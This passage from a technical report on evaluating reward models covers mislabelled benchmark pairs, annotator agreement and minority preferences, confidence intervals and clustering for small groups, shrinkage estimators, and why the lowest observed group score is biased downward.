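| RewardBench | Chat 13%, Chat Hard 10%, Safety 4%, Reasoning under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following 21%, Factuality 10%, Focus 10%, Mathematics 9%, Safety 7% |
| RM-Bench, chat | Hard 32%, Easy 15%, Normal 13% |
| RM-Bench, other domains | Code 10–12%, Safety 5–6%, Mathematics 1–3% |

These shares exclude cases where every generative model gave the same answer, most of which are correctly labelled. Including them would lower the RewardBench Chat figure from 13% to 9%.

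The 32% for hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench comes largely from the concise responses labeled as better, many of which are too short to be useful. In one comparison, the prompt asks for an escargot recipe, but the response labeled as better is a one-sentence summary and the one labeled as worse is a full recipe. A model that scores the full recipe higher is marked wrong and appears biased towards length.

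On RewardBench 2, all the top models score lowest on precise instruction following, which also has the highest share of flagged cases. Wrong labels probably don't explain why it ranks last. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 42.5% on it and 62.8% on mathematics, its next-lowest domain. Even if every flagged label were wrong and the model had been right each time, those scores would rise only to about 63% and 72%, and precise instruction following would still be lowest.

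A flagged case may not be an error, so it still needs review. The method also flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions from another test, apparently because stronger models converged on a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4 may make some of the same mistakes as the models whose answers it reviewed.

Human checks can give very different results. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had doctoral students relabel 50 RewardBench cases from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority of three annotators agreed with the original label in 98% of the cases. This suggests that label errors are not a main cause of low scores on RewardBench, though a sample of 50 across the whole benchmark gives little information about any one subset.

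Estimates also depend on how strict the checker is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited the test pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. Among 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but all three AI models consulted agreed on only 38 of them. Correcting the labels Gemini had rejected raised one model's accuracy from 68.45% to 69.18%. The effect is small because the search covered only about 5% of the pairs.

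### Labels that a program can check

Labels checked by a program, like those in the second part of PPE, don't depend on a voter's mood or the style of the answer. The groups with the fewest flags in the audit are also mostly ones where a known answer or a test shows which response is correct, such as RewardBench Reasoning and RM-Bench mathematics.

Program-made labels are reliable only for what the program checks, though. The code labels in RM-Bench come from unit tests, yet Land and Bikel's method flagged 10–12% of them. The tests passed one JavaScript function that returned a single number when the task asked for two. In RewardBench 2, programs check precise instruction following. One prompt required the word "aside" in the 15th sentence, and Land and Bikel judged that the response marked wrong met this requirement better than the one marked right. Evaluators should therefore check a sample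 of program-made labels too.

### Relabelling a sample of each group

The most direct check is to have people relabel a random sample from every group without seeing the original labels or any model's scores. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge multi-step tasks, had two annotators do this for a sample that covered its task types.

Checking only the pairs that the model got "wrong" is a tempting shortcut, but it misses every case where the model and the label made the same mistake. An evaluator should sample matches and mismatches separately. Let $f_1$ be the share of wrong labels among the matches and $f_2$ the share among the mismatches. Then

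$$a = m(1-f_1) + (1-m)f_2$$

If a reward model agrees with 70% of the labels in a group, and relabelling finds that 5% of the labels it agrees with and 40% of those it disagrees with are wrong, its accuracy against correct labels is 78.5%. This calculation works even if label errors are related to the model's errors, but it assumes that the new labels are right, so contested pairs need several annotators and a "no clear answer" option.

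Evaluators should also publish annotator agreement for each group, with an uncertainty interval, because a pooled figure can hide differences between groups. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports agreement by language for a different labelling task, and average agreement between two annotators ranges from 77% in Norwegian to 94% in Estonian.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree. Many studies report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most answers fall into one category. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but kappa was lower than for other qualities because 86% of the answers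 fell into one category. Preference pairs avoid this problem if the order of the two responses is random. Chance agreement is then 50%, so 63% agreement always corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

### Measuring the shortfall from a reference

An evaluator can compare a reward model's accuracy with a reference's on the same pairs instead of correcting the labels. The reference may be a strong model, a human rater or, for a minority's pairs, a model trained only on that minority's choices. If a group's labels are poor, the reference should score lower on that group too.

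The worst group by shortfall can differ from the worst group by raw accuracy. The scores below are from Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, for the judge model LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b and two possible references. A minus sign means LMUnit scores higher than the reference.

| Domain | LMUnit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shortfall | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 87.2 | 75.5 | −11.7 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
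| Precise instruction following | 54.4 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 66.3 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics | 72.7 | 89.8 | 17.1 | 77.6 | 4.9 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 88.1 | −3.2 | 96.7 | 5.4 |
| Focus | 96.8 | 80.5 | −16.3 | 98.4 | 1.6 |

LMUnit has its lowest raw score on precise instruction following, but it is furthest behind Gemini on mathematics. The low raw score suggests that the instruction-following cases are difficult in general, while Gemini's lead on mathematics shows that a much better score is possible there.

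With Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reference, precise instruction following is again the worst domain. That model agreed with probable label errors unusually often, and precise instruction following has the most of them, so some of the model's lead there may come from matching wrong labels. A reference should have no known exposure to the benchmark, and it is safer to report the shortfall against more than one reference.

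A model's best group by raw accuracy can be among its worst by shortfall. *DualEval* (2026) compares a public and a proprietary reward model on the same human choices. The public model's accuracy is lowest on coding (57.3%) and highest on mathematics (70.8%), but it trails the proprietary model by almost the same amount in both, 16.6 points on coding and 16.7 on mathematics.

Human raters can serve as a reference in the same way. *UrbanAlign* (2026) tested a method for predicting which of two images people find more "lively" or "boring". The method scored about 70% on both questions. Two random halves of the human voters agreed 78.4% of the time on "lively" and 85.5% on "boring", so the method fell 9 points short on "lively" and 15 on "boring". When individual raters serve as the reference, the label each rater is scored against has to exclude that rater's own vote.

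Shortfall can miss failures when the reference model is weak, because the gap is zero if both models do equally badly on a group. Label errors also shrink the measured gap. If the errors are random and occur at rate $e$, a true gap of $d$ is measured as $d(1-2e)$, so a 20-point gap appears as 10 points when $e = 25\%$. Evaluators should report raw accuracy alongside the shortfall for both reasons.

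### Noisy labels or a minority with different preferences

Calling labels noisy can become an excuse for ignoring people's preferences. If a tenth of the raters consistently want something different from the rest, an audit that treats the majority's choice as correct will count their labels as errors, and the model's low score on their pairs will look like a labelling problem.

Some common practices make this more likely. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI selected its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so high agreement may reflect who was hired. When preparing training data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues discarded many pairs whose labels conflicted with their own models' judgements, and they experimented with reversing those labels. The same filter on a test set would remove or reverse many of the votes in which a minority disagrees with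 the majority. Song and colleagues protect the most unusual 1.5% of prompts from deletion when they clean training data, which keeps rare topics but doesn't protect unusual opinions about common ones.

We can answer this objection by measuring disagreement within a group of raters separately from disagreement between groups. Suppose two minority raters agree on 85% of pairs, while a minority rater and a majority rater agree on only 40%. The minority's preferences then differ from the majority's but are consistent within the group. By the earlier formula, about 8% of the minority's labels are errors by their own standards. A model that followed their preferences could therefore score about 92% on their pairs, so one that scores 60% is predicting their preferences poorly.

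If minority raters agreed with one another on only 55% of pairs, the ceiling would be about 66%, and most of the same model's errors could come from the labels. Low agreement may also mean that the group contains subgroups with different preferences, so it makes sense to look for a finer division before attributing the disagreement to noise.

Measuring label accuracy within a group requires several raters from that group to judge the same pairs, and a record of each rater's group. If a dataset has only one vote per pair, as PPE does, you can't tell whether an unusual vote was a mistake or a preference that others share.

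## Sampling error in small groups

Even with correct labels, a reward model's measured accuracy on a small group can be far from its true accuracy. If its true accuracy is 70%, its score on 50 random pairs from the group will be below 64% or above 76% more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 pairs, this almost never happens.

### The standard error of one group's accuracy

To keep the formulas short, let $p$ be the true accuracy in one group and $\hat p$ the accuracy measured on $n$ pairs. If the pairs are independent random draws, the standard error of $\hat p$ is

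$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they usually put $\hat p$ in its place. The table gives the result in percentage points.

| True accuracy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. The error is largest when accuracy is near 50%. The worst group tends to have both low accuracy and few pairs, so its score is often the least certain.

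*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. A table of groups should therefore give a standard error for each group, because the standard error of the overall average is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the score for a group of 50.

### Intervals for small groups

The usual 95% confidence interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. For an accuracy of 70% measured on 50 pairs, the interval runs from 57% to 83%.

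This interval is unreliable when $n$ is small or $\hat p$ is close to 0 or 100%. The standard error is calculated from $\hat p$, so a lucky high score also makes the standard error look small. If the model gets every pair right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. With one or two mistakes, the upper end can go past 100%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how much this matters by simulating test sets with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On sets of 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results and recomputes the score, also fell short on small sets. When every answer is right, every resample is perfect too, so the bootstrap can't estimate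 the uncertainty.

Miller recommends the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works on thousands of questions, but point out that it doesn't suit a large benchmark made of small parts, because each part needs its own interval. Worst-group scores nearly always come from such parts.

The Wilson interval fixes the main fault by using the standard error that each candidate value of $p$ would imply. It contains every $p$ for which the measured accuracy is within $z = 1.96$ standard errors:

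$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the model got $k$ of $n$ pairs right, the lower end $p_L$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or more correct pairs would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end $p_U$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or fewer would have that probability:

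$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

For example, suppose a model gets 27 of the 28 pairs in RewardBench's smallest subset right, so that $\hat p$ is 96.4%. Then $z^2/n$ is 0.137, and the Wilson interval is centred on $(0.964 + 0.069)/1.137$, or 90.8%, with a half-width of 8.5 points. The table compares this with other methods and adds the case of a perfect score. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, which comes from a prior in which all accuracies are equally likely.

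| 95% interval | 27 of 28 right | 28 of 28 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.6% to 103.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 82.3% to 99.4% | 87.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 81.7% to 99.9% | 87.7% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 82.2% to 99.2% | 88.1% to 99.9% |

The last three methods give nearly the same intervals, while the normal interval's lower bound is about seven points too high in the first case and twelve in the second. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but Wilson coverage can fall slightly below 95% for some values. An evaluator who has to certify a minimum accuracy may therefore prefer Clopper–Pearson.

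### The smallest domains of RewardBench 2

Apart from Ties, the smallest domains in RewardBench 2 are precise instruction following (160 cases) and mathematics (183). Malik and colleagues report scores for these domains without error bars, but readers can work out how many cases each model got right. A score of 66.3% on 160 cases, for example, must mean 106 correct. The Wilson intervals for three of the models are as follows.

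| Model | Precise instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% (58.6 to 73.1) | 77.6% (71.0 to 83.0) |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4% (46.6 to 61.9) | 72.7% (65.8 to 78.6) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% (35.1 to 50.2) | 62.8% (55.6 to 69.5) |

Clopper–Pearson intervals extend about a third of a point further at each end. All the intervals are 12 to 15 points wide, so the decimal places in the scores mean very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.9% on precise instruction following, four points below the top model, but the standard error of that difference is 5.4 points.

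Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good, however. The first two models' intervals for precise instruction following overlap between 58.6% and 61.9%. If the models had judged separate cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, which again comes to 5.4 points. The 11.9-point gap would then have an interval from about 1 to 22 points, which excludes zero. The models actually judged the same cases, so comparing their results case by case could be more precise.

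The score for Ties, the smallest domain (102 questions), is only partly an accuracy, so a binomial interval doesn't directly apply. Anyone with the per-question results can compute the standard error from their spread. Without those results, the binomial formula still gives an upper limit on the standard error if the domain score is a plain average of question scores between 0 and 1, because scores with a given average vary most when they are all 0 or 1. For the top model's 81.2%, the limit is 3.9 points.

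### Pairs that succeed or fail together

All of these formulas assume that each pair adds independent information, but preference data often break this assumption. A dataset may contain several pairs from one prompt, or many votes from one person. If a model misjudges what a particular user wants, it will probably get several of that user's pairs wrong. Statisticians call a set of related pairs like this a cluster.

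Suppose every cluster contains $m$ pairs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two pairs in the same cluster. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger than the simple formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even a small within-user correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ almost halves the effective sample when each user contributes 20 pairs, because the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. A group of 400 pairs from 20 users is then worth about 205 independent pairs, and the standard error at 70% accuracy rises from 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The design effect ranges from 1 at $\rho = 0$, where clustering does not reduce the effective sample, to 20 at $\rho = 1$, where each user counts as a single pair.

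Miller measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. One was MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and allowing for the clusters gave 1.62. The ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions carry as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

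An evaluator with the individual results doesn't need to estimate $\rho$ first. Using $c_i$ again for the result on pair $i$, Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster $j$ before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_j \Big(\sum_{i \in j} (c_i - \hat p)\Big)^2}$$

If a cluster's deviations all point the same way, they add up to a large number. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel.

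When clusters differ in size, the $m$ in the formula should be the average weighted by cluster size, $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$. The simple average, which is 2.6 votes per voter in PPE, understates the effect of clustering. Suppose a language group has 100 votes, of which one person cast 40 and 60 other people cast one each. The simple average is 1.6 votes per person, but the weighted average is 16.6. With $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 1.78, and the 100 votes give about as much information as 56 independent votes.

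The evaluator should cluster by whatever would be new in future use. If the model will serve new users, that means clustering by user, even when every prompt is different. In RM-Bench, the cluster is the case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

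The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of clusters, and a small group may have only a handful. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals missed the true value too often on small clustered sets, even with the clustering correction. The only method that maintained its coverage was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution. A simpler approximation is to compute the Wilson interval with the effective sample size in place of $n$.

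### How many pairs a group needs

To place an accuracy within $d$ of the truth with 95% confidence, set $1.96 \times SE$ equal to $d$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the pairs are independent, measuring an accuracy of 70% with a margin of error of ten points takes about 80 pairs, five points about 320, and three points about 900. With the design effect of 1.95 from the example above, the three-point margin takes about 1,750 pairs.

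Detecting a difference between two models takes more pairs than measuring one of them roughly. The calculation also needs a target for statistical power, the probability of finding a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $V$ depends on the design. If the two models score separate sets of pairs, $V$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ for each model. For accuracies of 70% and 75%, that is $0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975$, so each model needs about 1,250 pairs.

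If both models score the same pairs, $V$ is the variance of the difference between their results. That difference is zero whenever both are right or both are wrong, so only pairs where exactly one model is right contribute. If the models disagree in correctness on 15% of the pairs, with the better model alone right on 10% and the weaker model alone right on 5%, $V$ is approximately 0.15 and about 470 pairs are enough. At 25% disagreement, the requirement rises to about 785. Using the same pairs helps because the same ones are usually hard for different reward models. Two models with unrelated errors would disagree on 40%, and scoring the same pairs would not reduce the number needed per model.

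The same reasoning applies to a benchmark domain. If two models disagree on 15% of the cases in a group of 160, only 24 cases distinguish them. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would then occur about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, while one at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. One model would therefore have to lead by 12 cases, or 7.5 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

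Miller does a similar calculation and finds that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, under assumptions that seem reasonable for language models. He therefore advises that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. RewardBench 2 has that many in total, but none of its domains does. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for clustered errors and paired comparisons, cites a 2020 result that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the differences that papers report.

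Paired analysis requires the result for every pair, but most publications give only percentages. Benchmark designers could solve this by releasing the scores that each reward model gave to each response. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal and bootstrap intervals for the paired difference had poor coverage on small sets, and they recommend a Bayesian interval here too.

### Variation that more test pairs don't remove

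A standard error computed from the test pairs applies to one trained reward model. It doesn't include how much the score would change if someone retrained the model with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the training data and other chance elements. That variation matters a great deal for a claim that one training method beats another, but not for choosing between two downloadable models.

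Little has been published on how much reward models' accuracy varies with the random seed. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, but their main comparison shows only the best run for each combination of base model and training data, which overstates what a typical run would achieve. An appendix lists two pairs of models with identical settings. One pair averages 60.0% and 59.1% across the six domains of RewardBench 2, and the other averages 72.9% and 71.9%. Different seeds would explain these gaps, though the paper doesn't give the cause. Accuracy on a single domain can vary more than the six-domain average.

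Training several models and averaging their scores reduces the variation between runs but not the sampling error of the test set. If ten runs are scored on the same 160 cases, anything unusual about those cases can affect all ten scores.

Language models that act as judges add another source of variation, because they may give a different verdict each time they are asked the same question. Miller separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance of repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces the second. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest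 reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero to save computation. At that setting, the judge always gives its most likely answer. In an example with true-or-false questions, it then gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the total variance is as high as with a single random answer. An ordinary reward model has no such randomness by design and should give the same response the same score every time.

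A reward model's accuracy may vary between runs even on the same preference pairs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran beaver-7b-v1.0-cost three times on the same pairs, changing only the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. Accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. The test had 985 prompts, so the sampling error was about 1.6 points. The five-point shift was about three times as large, and adding more pairs would not have removed it.

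The investigation found several causes. The software sometimes cut off the end of a long text, including the final marker where the model should produce its score. The user had also put the conversations in the wrong format for the model. With the correct format and changes to how the software shortened and padded texts, accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes. A separate fault affected models based on DeBERTa, an older language model. Five identical copies of one text received scores between −1.98 and −2.74 when processed together.

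Some variation remained after the repairs, because computers round slightly differently when they process numbers in different arrangements. A pair whose two scores are nearly equal can then switch from right to wrong. Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3% as unavoidable for most results, and suggests that models with a larger average gap between better and worse responses should vary less. The reruns don't clearly support this. A strong model with an average gap of 2.64 changed by 1.1 points between batch sizes, while the beaver model, with a gap of −0.16, changed by 0.9.

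In a group of 40 pairs, one pair switching between correct and incorrect moves the score by 2.5 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore use the same batch size, numerical precision and conversation format for every model. They can also run the test twice with different batch sizes and report how many pairs in each group switched.

### Borrowing data from other groups

When an evaluator cannot collect more pairs for a small group, they can use results from other groups to improve its estimate. If a model scores about 80% in most groups, a score of 60% on 40 pairs is probably partly bad luck, so the evaluator can adjust the estimate toward 80%. Several methods do this systematically, which adds some bias but reduces random error.

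Empirical Bayes is the simplest of them to write down. Each group gets a mixture of its own measured accuracy $\hat A_g$ and a prediction $f_g$, which may be the average of all groups or the output of a regression:

$$\tilde A_g = w_g \hat A_g + (1 - w_g) f_g \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}$$

Here $s_g$ is the standard error of the group's accuracy, and $\tau$ is the typical distance between true accuracies and predictions. A large group has a small $s_g$, so its estimate stays mostly at its measured accuracy, while a small group's estimate moves towards the prediction. To estimate $\tau^2$, the evaluator averages the squared distances between measured and predicted accuracies, then subtracts the part due to sampling error. If the result is negative, the evaluator sets $\tau^2$ to zero, and every group's estimate equals its prediction.

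Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this on language models answering multiple-choice questions. They drew small samples from large datasets with at least 40 groups each, estimated the accuracy in every group, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method's average squared error was 30% lower than that of the groups' own scores and 20% lower than that of the regression predictions alone. Its confidence intervals were 20% narrower on average, partly because they were less reliable. Most had coverage above 90%, but the ordinary intervals met the 95% target. The method also did slightly worse than the groups' own scores on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, where most groups were large.

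Structured regression estimates each group's score using data from other groups that share its attributes. Korean coding prompts, for instance, share a language with other Korean prompts and a task with other coding prompts. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, predict each group's score from a constant, an effect for each of its attributes and an effect for their combination. A penalty on the size of the effects controls how much each group's estimate depends on data from other groups. The regression reproduces the measured scores when there is no penalty and gives all groups the same score when the penalty is very large. Cross-validation chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing each candidate on data left out of the fit.

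The main experiment evaluated a model that predicts hospital readmission, using samples of 5,000 diabetes patients in 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Structured regression gave much smaller errors than scoring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower, and their coverage stayed close to the intended level. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate as structured regression overall, though it was marginally better on large groups and tended to be worse on small ones.

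*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also combines attribute effects with an individual effect for each group, but it chooses the amount of borrowing using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates a method's error without knowing the true values. This avoids setting aside part of an already small dataset. SureMap can also borrow from other people's evaluations of the same model, using only their group scores and group sizes. Two companies that test the same reward model on private data could share those figures without sharing any conversations.

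SureMap's gains were largest with such outside data. In one experiment, the same income-prediction model was evaluated separately on census records from each of 50 US states and territories. SureMap's average error in a typical state was half that of separate group scores, and its error was higher in only two states. In a speech recognition experiment, its error was 2 to 3.5 times lower on all 20 sets of recordings. With a single dataset, SureMap was clearly more accurate than competing methods on hospital and census data, but only about as accurate as an older method on speech.

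None of these experiments involved reward models, and the size of the gain depends on how similar the groups are. A reward model's accuracy on paraphrases of ordinary chat may predict its accuracy on slightly different chat. But if the model has learned to reward length, that accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter.

### When borrowing hides a failure

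Suppose a reward model's group accuracies average 80%, with a spread $\tau$ of 5 points, and one group of 40 pairs scores 60%. The group's standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/40}$, or 7.7 points. Its weight under empirical Bayes is

$$w_g = \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.006} = 0.29$$

The adjusted estimate is $0.29 \times 60\% + 0.71 \times 80\%$, or about 74%. The adjustment makes an alarming score look only mildly disappointing, and if the group's true accuracy is 60%, it hides most of the failure.

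The 74% estimate is sensible if the group's true accuracy is a typical draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A true accuracy of 60% would then be four standard deviations below the mean, so bad luck in sampling is the better explanation for the low score. But groups with serious failures are often unlike the others. A model may handle twenty topics well and fail on a twenty-first because its training data contained nothing similar, and the spread among the first twenty can't then be used to predict its accuracy on the last.

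The methods are also designed to keep the average error across all groups low, even if that means a large error on one of them. This is a problem for someone who wants to know about that one group. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap makes groups look more alike than they are, which can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness, and they urge users to examine confidence intervals too. But an interval based on the same assumptions isn't enough. In the example, the empirical Bayes interval would run from about 66% to 82%, which excludes 60%, even though that may be the true value.

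Regression on shared attributes reduces the danger when groups with the same attribute also share the failure. If the reward model does badly in every group where the better response is shorter, the regression will already predict low accuracy for such a group. When a failure is confined to one combination of attributes, such as legal questions in Korean, the group's estimated accuracy is still pulled towards the average.

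It makes sense to report the adjusted estimate next to the group's own score and Wilson interval. For 24 correct out of 40, that interval runs from 44.6% to 73.7%. The adjusted estimate of 74.1% lies just outside it, which suggests that the group may not resemble the others. Larger samples also reduce the problem without a change of method. With 400 pairs at 60%, the adjusted estimate would be 64%. About 80 new pairs are enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from one of 74% at 80% power, so for a group that matters, collecting them is safer than relying on either number.

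## Why the lowest observed score is biased downward

The lowest of several measured group accuracies is, on average, below the true worst-group accuracy. Each group's measured accuracy can be too high or too low, and over many test sets these errors average to zero. But the group that comes last in a given test often does so partly because its test pairs happened to be hard for the model. This bias occurs even if every label is right and every group is a fair random sample.

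### The proof

Let $w$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy, so that $A_w = A_{\text{worst}}$. In any test set, the lowest score over all groups can't be higher than the score of this one group:

$$\hat A_{\min} \le \hat A_w$$

Now average both sides over all the test sets that the evaluator might have drawn. The score of a single fixed group is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages to its true accuracy:

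$$E[\hat A_{\min}] \le E[\hat A_w] = A_{\text{worst}}$$

The lowest observed score can never exceed $\hat A_w$, and it falls below $\hat A_w$ whenever another group scores lower than $w$ by chance. This holds regardless of the groups' sizes and whether they overlap.

Most research on this effect concerns the highest of several estimates, because people usually want to pick the best option. The effect is then called the "winner's curse" or "optimizer's curse". The results also apply to the lowest score, with the signs reversed. For the lowest score, a theorem in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) implies that the bias is zero only if the truly worst group has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every possible test set.

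### How large the bias is

The bias is easiest to calculate when $K$ groups have the same size $n$ and the same true accuracy $p$. The minimum is above a value $x$ only if all $K$ scores are above it:

$$P(\hat A_{\min} > x) = P(\hat A_g > x)^K$$

A single score has an 84% chance of being no more than one standard error below the truth. The chance that 20 independent scores all manage this is $0.84^{20}$, or about 3%. The lowest of 20 scores is therefore almost always more than one standard error too low. On average,

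$$E[\hat A_{\min}] \approx p - m_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the square root is the standard error of one group's score and $m_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the expected lowest score when every group is truly at 80%.

| Groups | $m_K$ | 100 pairs per group | 500 pairs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
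| 5 | 1.16 | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% | 75.5% |

With 20 groups of 100 pairs, the standard error is 4 points and the bias is $1.87 \times 4$, or about 7.5 points. Exact binomial probabilities give an expected minimum of 72.3%, so the normal approximation is good here. The lowest score is 75% or less in 94% of test sets, and 70% or less in a fifth of them.

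The bias is much larger for very small groups. If a reward model were truly 65% accurate in each of 100 rarer languages in PPE, with 20 pairs per language, its lowest observed score would average about 38%. The model would appear to do much worse than chance in some language, even though it does equally well in all of them.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Adding groups increases the bias, but more and more slowly. Going from 10 groups to 20 adds 0.33 standard errors, and going from 50 to 100 adds 0.26. Making the groups smaller has a larger effect, because the bias is proportional to the standard error.

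Splitting a fixed test set has both effects at once. Suppose 2,000 pairs all come from groups with a true accuracy of 80%. The expected observed minimum is 77.7% with five groups, 75.6% with ten, 72.5% with 20 and 67.8% with 40. An earlier section showed that splitting can lower the true minimum by exposing a weak part of a group, but here the observed minimum falls even though there is no weak part to expose.

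The number of groups can grow quickly when attributes are combined. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from six personal attributes, including nationality and ethnic background. They also argue that a fairness measure shouldn't improve just because someone drops the data on group identity. The observed minimum fails this requirement, since an evaluator can usually raise it by merging or leaving out small groups.

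Using several of the lowest scores reduces dependence on a single unlucky group. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Top-M worst group accuracy" for tuning image classifiers on data with many groups, and reports that it led to better final worst-group accuracy. Averaging several low scores reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it. With 20 equal groups of 100 pairs, the average of the five lowest scores is still about 4.9 points too low, compared with 7.5 for the minimum alone. The average also measures something different from the minimum, because it can hide a severe failure in one group.

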